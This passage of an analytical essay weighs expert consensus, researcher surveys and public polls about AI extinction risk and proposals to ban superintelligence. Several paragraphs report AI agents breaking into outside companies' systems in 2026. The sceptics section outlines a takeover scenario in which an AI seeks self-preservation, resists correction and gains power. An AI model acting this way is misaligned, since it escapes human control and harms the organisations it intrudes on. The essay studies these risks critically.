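The comparison shows that a moral demand can come before its legal definition. But campaigners against child labor could point to children at work, and a legislator could turn their demand into a minimum age and a limit on hours. No superintelligence exists yet, and people who sign a call to ban it may have very different systems in mind.

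Tegmark supplied more of a plan in November, when he debated Ball in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, published by Shapira. He proposed safety standards like those for medicines. A company would have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that the harms from its system were small enough to accept, and the law would not need to define superintelligence. Ball observed that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban. Tegmark did not object to the description and said he had taken the idea from how governments treat other technologies.

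Both sides can find support in that exchange. The aim came first and a proposal followed, as Alexander said it could. Ball was now arguing about how broad a regulator's powers would be, and he accepted that extreme risks are a classic case for public policy beyond lawsuits after the event. But the signers had called for a prohibition, and some might consider licensing a retreat.

Ball objected more to the conditions for lifting the ban than he would have to a flat "never". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he imagined that the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

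### What followed the statements, and what they caused

Officials noticed the 2023 statement quickly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Asked about it, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that "we must first mitigate its risks". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper about how societies assess risks, describes how the question of whether AI endangers humanity's existence reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. These discussions came before the British government's AI summit that November.

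Sunak's remark is good evidence that the sentence reached a head of government, but much weaker evidence that it caused anything his government did later. GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and Sam Altman's proposal for an international agency had all come in the same three months, and any of them might have brought the subject to a minister's attention. Before crediting the sentence with the summit, one would want an official's account of why the government decided to hold it, or a comparison with a similar country where everything else happened but nobody heard about the sentence, though such a country is hard to imagine.

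Signature totals have the same problem. The 2025 statement had 32,214 names when Mowshowitz wrote about it soon after the launch, and about three quarters of its eventual signers added theirs after that. They may have been waiting for others to sign first, or they may have only heard about the statement later.

A statement can also do harm. Mowshowitz declined to sign the 2023 pause letter but was at first glad that it existed, a reaction he now considers a mistake. He believes the letter weakened the one-sentence statement that followed. He says opponents used the letter for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if all such people had wanted a pause in 2023. Krishnan's "Stop AI" label fits this account, since the 2025 signers had not asked anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

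However, this is one participant's impression, and people who wanted to mock the warnings could have found other material. Three heads of leading AI companies still signed the extinction sentence two months after the pause letter. The letter may even have helped by making a sentence with no policy in it look moderate. If it did damage, it probably made opponents harder to persuade rather than signers harder to recruit.

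Opponents of a statement can publish lists too. In July 2023 BCS, the professional body formerly known as the British Computer Society, released an open letter in which more than 1,300 signers called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. That was well over three times the number who had signed the extinction sentence at its launch. Neither group was a random sample of AI experts, so comparing the counts reveals little about expert opinion. But the BCS letter made it common knowledge that many people in computing rejected the warning. After that, a minister could cite a list for either view, and researchers who doubted the danger knew that others did too.

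Signatures also become outdated. Mowshowitz thinks many people's positions on AI risk have become worse since 2023 and suggests asking the signers of the one-sentence statement to reaffirm it. A new list would show who still agrees, although some signers might refuse only because they have changed employers.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the 2023 sentence objected to its subject. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics at Human Rights Watch wanted scientists to concentrate on known risks. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru distrusted warnings from people who had put billions of dollars into AI companies.

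*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar view from a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which called apocalyptic fears exaggerated but did not rule out catastrophe. The committee did not want these fears to distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The paper goes further and argues that wealthy parties in the global North talk about extinction while ignoring people who are suffering now. It mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya went through before today's language models existed.

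Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, replied to such criticism in 2023 that societies can manage several risks at once. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

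If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. Most of the estimates point slightly the other way:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
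| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing 69 hypotheses. Only one estimate supports the critics, a fall of 0.42 points in May 2024, and its p-value is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The fall did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger. The headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

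This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about years of such coverage, since the participants read five headlines in one sitting. It also doesn't directly test the House of Lords committee's worry, which was about policymakers. A person answering a survey can give every risk a high score, but a ministry has limited staff, and a legislature can debate only so many bills in a year. To test that version of the objection, someone would have to track hearings, bills and research grants before and after May 2023, and separate the effect of the statement from the effect of GPT-4.

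## What counts as scientific consensus, and whether AI researchers have one

The signers of the 2025 statement want a ban on superintelligence to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably. Such a consensus requires both agreement among the relevant experts and shared evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) adds that the evidence must build up over time and be rigorous, meaning that other researchers can see how it was produced, repeat the work and find the method sound. Experts can agree without such evidence because an idea is fashionable or suits their employers, and they can disagree about what the evidence shows even when there is plenty of it.

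### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Outsiders mostly can't judge the evidence themselves, so they have to decide how much to trust the experts' agreement. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes reported that she had read the abstracts of 928 published papers on climate change and found none that rejected the view that human activity was warming the planet. Because she counted papers rather than people, each paper she counted came with evidence that reviewers had examined. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019) she argued that agreement deserves trust when a diverse community reaches it after its members have had a real chance to criticise one another.

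Superintelligence doesn't exist, so there is no comparable body of research on it. Researchers publish experiments on today's models, but they disagree about whether the results apply to far more capable systems.

In 2013, the philosopher Boaz Miller asked how to distinguish agreement based on knowledge from agreement produced by luck, pressure or a shared interest. He suggested three signs that agreement is based on knowledge: the experts use their terms in the same sense and accept the same standards of evidence; different kinds of evidence seem to point to the same conclusion; and the people who agree are socially diverse, which makes a common bias a poor explanation.

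The 2023 one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk had socially diverse signatories, including Chinese professors, American company heads and a climate campaigner. But they shared no standard of evidence and may not have had the same danger in mind.

Joint statements can also hide how much their signers disagree. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher John Beatty, describes a panel of geneticists who had to recommend an acceptable level of radiation exposure in the 1950s. They disagreed, but publicly accepted a common position because they feared losing their authority if the disagreement showed. A group can do this even when few of its members would have chosen the position on their own. The geneticists at least had to name a dose, which others could later test. Because the 2023 signers named no probability, their sentence hides a wider range of opinion and gives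 regulators less specific guidance.

### What a list of names leaves out

People cite signatures as evidence of consensus. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, poses a significant threat of catastrophe. They mention the hundreds of "luminaries" who signed the 2023 statement, Yoshua Bengio's personal estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Those respondents are a minority, though someone who sees a 5% chance can also consider it a significant threat. The claim may still be true, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

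A list of signatories doesn't show what share of AI researchers agree with the statement, because it leaves out the people who refused to sign and those who never heard of it.

Signers also select themselves, and self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University who came to hear about the risk of extinction from AI. Before the event, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the gap is so large that most of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

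Fame is also a poor substitute for expertise. Prince Harry's signature drew attention to the 2025 statement but wasn't evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligent machine. It is harder to judge how much weight to give the signatures of famous scientists from a neighbouring field.

### The Royal Society letter

On 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, to express "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development. They called the situation an emergency and asked the society to use its influence to tell the government and the media so. They warned that it may be too late to act by the time the danger is obvious to the wider public. Almost 200 researchers had signed the letter when Times Higher Education reported on it.

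The signers, who were mathematicians, wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now work at the level of the top human mathematicians in many areas of mathematics. They inferred that the same systems are probably about as strong in cybersecurity, controlling autonomous weapons and developing biological agents. They concluded that nobody should dismiss warnings of extinction from former employees of AI companies as "hype".

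Few people are better placed than mathematicians to judge the premise, since OpenAI's model had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that mathematicians had worked on for some 90 years. But inferring from mathematics to other abilities takes the signers outside their field. Mathematics is unusually easy to train on because a computer can check a proof, while making a pathogen takes a laboratory and a good deal of practical skill. The inference looks sound for cybersecurity, since OpenAI's agents had broken into outside companies two months earlier. Whether great ability leads to a real chance of extinction depends on what the systems would do with it, and mathematicians have no special knowledge of that.

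The Royal Society has roughly 1,800 fellows and foreign members, so the original 42 were a little over 2% of them. The rest did not necessarily disagree, since most fellows work in other sciences and many may never have seen the letter. The letter is best read as expert testimony about how good AI has become at mathematics, along with a reasonable but less expert worry.

### What researchers say when someone asks them

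Surveys improve on signatures because the organisers know how many people they asked. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues ran the best-known one in October 2023. They wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those invited. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

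A response rate of 15% leaves a lot of room for error. Among respondents, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the people who didn't respond agreed, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey can't show where the true share falls between them.

Critics objected more to the question. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because it asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers are worried, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

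For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had published AI papers. In the summer of 2024, they emailed 99,516 of them and analysed 4,260 replies. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Only about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

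The 3% figure doesn't show that researchers disbelieve in the danger, though people sometimes use it that way. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still worry most about fraud, because fraud is happening now. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that another 4% of the answers were about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. Even combined, the two groups are small. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey, and the replies they analysed came from about 4% of the people they wrote to. The answers also predate the agents that broke into other companies' systems.

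In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined the reasons behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and received 111 replies. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements, presumably because they think the danger is real but others exaggerate it.

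The most elaborate recent exercise is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. It ran three rounds with 272 experts from September to November 2025, and they rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 12% if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so these figures are little guide to the chance of extinction. The panelists already studied AI risk. The team could track 826 experts from invitation to reply, and 20% of them took part. Most of the other panelists volunteered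 or came through professional networks.

Two surveys from 2026 are more current. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the standing panel whose predictions it tracks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. In October, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and fewer than 8% found it not at all plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten points, and there is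 no reason to think this sample was random.

### Where the agreement stops

The results look less contradictory if we separate three questions: whether there is a serious risk, how large it is, and what to do about it.

| Survey | Is there a serious risk? | How large is it? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Median answer above zero | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, for extinction or similar | – |
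| Field, published 2025 | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned | 43% say people overstate it | Little agreement on when to build human-level AI or better |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Above 5% for all 24 risks, even with precautions | Sharp disagreement about catastrophic outcomes | Agreement that developers and governments are responsible; no question on which measures work |
| Cybernews, 2026 | 64% find a major risk from self-improving AI plausible | 30% find it very plausible | Almost 40% would slow the most advanced AI |

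Most researchers in these samples accept that the risk deserves attention. This agreement fits the 2023 sentence reasonably well, although it rests more on judgment than on shared evidence.

Researchers disagree about the size of the risk. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. The gap did not close in 2026. In September, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

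Such numbers change as people repeat them. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the estimate to Hubinger, but the summary at the top shortens "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would leave about four years. Times Higher Education attributed a 10% chance by the end of the decade to Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Several eminent people repeating 10% is therefore weaker evidence than several independent measurements would be.

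Agreement on remedies is even patchier. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which is apparently about the Cybernews survey, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A majority that small is not a consensus, and slowing and stopping are very different policies. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a Pew Research Center survey in which both AI experts and the public wanted more regulation, but this is broad agreement on a vague goal.

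AI researchers may not be the only relevant experts, because choosing a remedy requires knowledge of politics and law. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. The experts were otherwise split on where AI is heading.

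None of these results measures whether researchers agree on a safe way to build superintelligence, which is the consensus the 2025 signers would require. The closest survey item is Field's statement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Only 35% agreed, so the signers' condition is far from met.

### Why the experts disagree

Some AI researchers are thinking of different dangers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accidents and deliberate misuse, such as a small group using AI to make a biological weapon, from an AI system that pursues its own goals. One of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents said they were not worried about a machine "gone rogue" but feared what armies and corporations would do with much simpler AI. Two researchers could both put the chance of disaster at 10% and want different precautions.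 Even the Delphi panelists, who worked from written definitions, may have imagined different routes to the same catastrophe.

Field's preferred explanation is unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gain resources, since it can't achieve the goal if someone turns it off. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

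I would not put much weight on this explanation alone, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Field also had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other new technologies, and their opinions barely changed. More reading might have a larger effect, but the experiment provides no evidence that researchers would agree if someone explained the arguments to them.

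Researchers also disagree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In Field's survey, which defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at research, 42% agreed that it is too far away to be worth worrying about. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey said AGI already existed, under a looser definition. These definitions differ too much to meet Miller's condition that experts mean the same thing by their terms.

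Forecasts have also struggled to keep up with AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in surveys by Grace and colleagues moved from 2061 to 2047, but cautions that such surveys are subject to framing, selection and anchoring effects. The institute's panel was asked to predict the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

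Better data could settle some of this if researchers agreed on what to measure, but they have no accepted test of safety. European law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them by "state of the art" methods, and Bommasani points out that nobody has settled what those are. Researchers also disagree about which models need scrutiny. An American executive order under President Biden set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. Some experts think such thresholds work if regulators apply them well, while others consider computation a poor guide to danger.

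### The sceptics' case

The most popular objection, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, leaves open whether the danger is real. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two further arguments. One is that the real source of danger is human weakness, because people choose how to use AI. The other is that a catastrophe would take many steps to unfold, and people could intervene at each checkpoint along the way. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this account of the sceptics does not come from a neutral party.)

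The second argument is stronger, because moderate disagreements about each step towards an AI takeover produce a large disagreement about the outcome. The usual story has five steps: people fail to specify what they want, the system adopts aims such as self-preservation, it improves itself very quickly, it resists correction, and it is capable enough to win. A sceptic who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3%, for the whole story. Someone who gives each step 90% gets 59%. No experiment has yet settled whether any of the five steps would happen with superintelligence.

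Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have developed the idea of checkpoints into a broader view of AI as "normal technology". They argue that a technology changes the world only as people adopt it, and that adoption is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. This gives companies and regulators time to notice and fix problems. O'Donovan and colleagues think most researchers' worries fit this view better than they fit fears of superintelligence.

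The events of 2026 have weakened scepticism about whether AI will keep improving. In a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, but anyone who took that to mean progress would soon stop has been wrong so far. A sceptic can accept that AI proves famous theorems and still doubt that it could take over, since it depends on people for electricity, chips and permission to act. The sceptic can even cite OpenAI's pause in training after the July break-ins as a checkpoint that worked.

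But it worked after the agents had entered other companies' systems, and a more capable system might leave less time to respond. The five-step story is also too strict, because a system that improved itself slowly could still become dangerous, and misuse needs hardly any of the steps. If nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe, a confident 1% is as unjustified as a confident 50%. The sceptics give good reasons to reject any claim of consensus that AI will probably destroy humanity, but they have not shown a consensus that superintelligence would be safe. Most don't try to, because they doubt that anyone will build it soon.

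### Who could establish a consensus?

The leading candidate is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the 2023 British summit. Bengio led 96 experts in writing the first edition, published in 2025, and 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. A second edition followed in 2026. The report is mainly meant to gather evidence and record existing agreement. Bommasani considers it the best summary of its kind but thinks its authors are already too busy to also build agreement among experts.

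The United Nations General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its membership is broader than that of any conference committee, and it has a formal link to governments, which also exposes it to politics. Soon after the panel was founded, Bommasani wrote that its exact function was unclear and that remarks Donald Trump made at the United Nations that September might have put its role in jeopardy.

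Bommasani would give the job to NeurIPS, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He proposes starting with a standing working group, a track for policy papers, and debates with surveys before and after. The conference already brings together researchers from most branches of AI, so its conclusions would be hard to dismiss as the work of a faction. It also depends heavily on money from AI companies, whose employees attend in large numbers. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, but those rules were designed for reviewing papers, and much more money would be at stake in a finding that superintelligence is unsafe.

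His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United Nations established in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions and disciplines. The authors argue until they reach a position rather than voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. Governments then go through the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the evidence. Because the authors have an accepted way to report disagreement, it is harder for them to hide it the way Beatty's geneticists did.

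Using the climate panel as a model for AI has two drawbacks. Critics say that by seeking agreement, the panel favours expected outcomes and plays down extreme ones, because experts agree least about extremes. With AI, the extreme outcomes are the main reason for wanting a consensus. The climate panel is also slow. It has produced six full assessments in 37 years, while the forecasting panel's estimate for the end of 2026 was nearly out of date within three weeks.

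Bommasani suggests starting with the modest questions of which evaluations to trust and which models a rule should cover. Answering them would not settle whether superintelligence is safe, but experts who disagree about the odds of extinction could still agree on what makes a good test. Without a good test, they would have little shared evidence on which to base a consensus about safety.

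## What public buy-in means and how it is measured

The 2025 signers' other condition, "strong public buy-in", has no agreed test either. A politician might take it to mean majority approval in a poll. Someone else might insist on informed approval from a representative group who have heard both sides and debated the question, since most people who answer polls have probably given superintelligence little thought. A lawyer would probably look to elected bodies, which can consent on the public's behalf. A company might be satisfied if nobody protests, since that is roughly how people accepted the search engine and the smartphone.

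These tests can give opposite results for the same public. In October 2026, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted the development of powerful AI slowed or halted, according to the Hindustan Times, which did not name the poll. By that measure, the companies racing to build it lacked public buy-in. But Americans had also elected a president who opposed restraints on AI and a Congress that had not stopped the companies. Because citizens normally give consent through elections, the companies could cite those results as evidence of buy-in.

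The word "strong" seems to rule out a mere absence of protest, and perhaps a bare majority in a poll too. The signers' wording also requires the people who want to build superintelligence to win support before they start, whereas if silence counted as consent, opponents would have to organise to stop it.

### The poll released with the 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute published a poll, run by a consultancy, alongside its statement. The poll covered 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman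 AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

The 64% combines two groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits it into 30% who said "never" and 34% who would accept superhuman AI once it is shown to be safe. (The institute funds Transformer's publisher.) If scientists reached a consensus that it was safe and everyone in the 34% believed them, that group and the 5% who already want it quickly would make up 39% of adults. The "never" group would presumably still object, so strong buy-in would depend on the remaining 31%, who gave some other answer or none. Meeting the scientific condition would therefore not guarantee meeting the public one.

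Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized the result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" in the press release that Hardin wrote. He apparently subtracted the 5% from 100, which counts everyone who was undecided or wanted a moderate pace as an opponent of the race. The 64% is a much better guide to how many people share the signers' view.

Two other results suggest that many respondents chose whichever cautious option they were offered. In the same poll, 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64% favoured an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% endorsed both. Someone could consistently want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but it seems unlikely that so many people had that sequence in mind.

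### How the question and the sample change the answer

Pollsters with no stake in the statement have also found that the public is cautious about AI, though they mostly asked about the pace of AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) give results from the first half of the year. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describe polls in which people chose between caution and speed.

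| Reported by | When | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vox | July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | U.S. adults | Too quickly, right pace, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
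| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | U.S. adults | Pace of AI's advance | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, about a quarter, 8% |

Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, so its results are less similar to AP-NORC's than they first appear. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of three answers, which add up to 99% in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Among people who gave an opinion, 75% in Pew's sample and 65% in AP-NORC's thought AI was moving too fast. Opinion may have softened between February and September, or people who would have said "not sure" may have chosen "about right" instead. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

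Wording already had a large effect on poll results in 2023. In the poll that Vox reported, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes another survey from about the same time in which just under half thought the pace of AI was too fast, 30% thought it was fine, 19% were uncertain and 2.5% found it too slow. People who are content with the current pace, or have no view of it, may still prefer slowing down when the alternative is speeding up.

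According to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Few people would object to an off switch if nobody mentions its cost or asks whether it would work. A brief statement is similarly easy to agree with, and a legislator could not infer from the survey result what voters would give up for safety.

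Most Americans seem to want AI progress to slow rather than stop. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A president could cite that poll for or against a slowdown. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites a similar Ipsos poll from March 2026, in which 66% of Americans said AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. A country could ban superintelligence and still race to build other kinds of AI, so these results are consistent with support for such a ban, though few respondents were answering a question about one.

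They also want a slowdown for different reasons. In an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57% called AI bad for society, while half said it was good for them personally. Voters asked to choose between economic disruption and loss of human control lean towards economic disruption as the bigger worry, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. Public support for slowing down is therefore another incompletely theorized agreement, and it could shrink if the government protected people's jobs without addressing the other dangers.

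The choice of sample matters as much as the wording. Pollsters have put the one-sentence 2023 statement, word for word, to several groups. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. In 2024, about 40% of 273 students polled by the Harvard Undergraduate Association agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 93% of an audience that came to hear about extinction risk at Harvard in March 2026 agreed before the event began. These gaps are far too large to be explained by sampling error. AI improved between the polls, but time alone can't explain the pattern, because the students answered later than the voters and agreed much less.

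A national sample is the right way to measure public buy-in, so of the three figures, 70% is the relevant one. It is more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction in the October 2026 poll. Many people evidently think a risk can deserve priority without being high, which is reasonable, since governments prepare for pandemics they consider unlikely in any given year.

### Do people change their minds?

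American opinion has shifted somewhat against AI as a whole. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. These trends don't show whether arguments caused the shift.

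At the Harvard event, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or something similarly severe, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (61%) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

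Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The share who strongly agreed with the 2023 sentence rose from 73% to 85%, though overall agreement was already too high to rise much.

Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, so the main speaker was measuring his own success. They had no comparison group, and the audience answered the second survey immediately, in a room where raising their estimates may have felt polite. Soares and Kestin acknowledge the risk of social pressure but point out that the answers were anonymous. Nobody knows how many of the nine newcomers still held their new view a month later. The pattern is still plausible, but if people who know little about the subject can shift by 12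 points on average in an hour, a persuasive speaker on the other side might shift them back.

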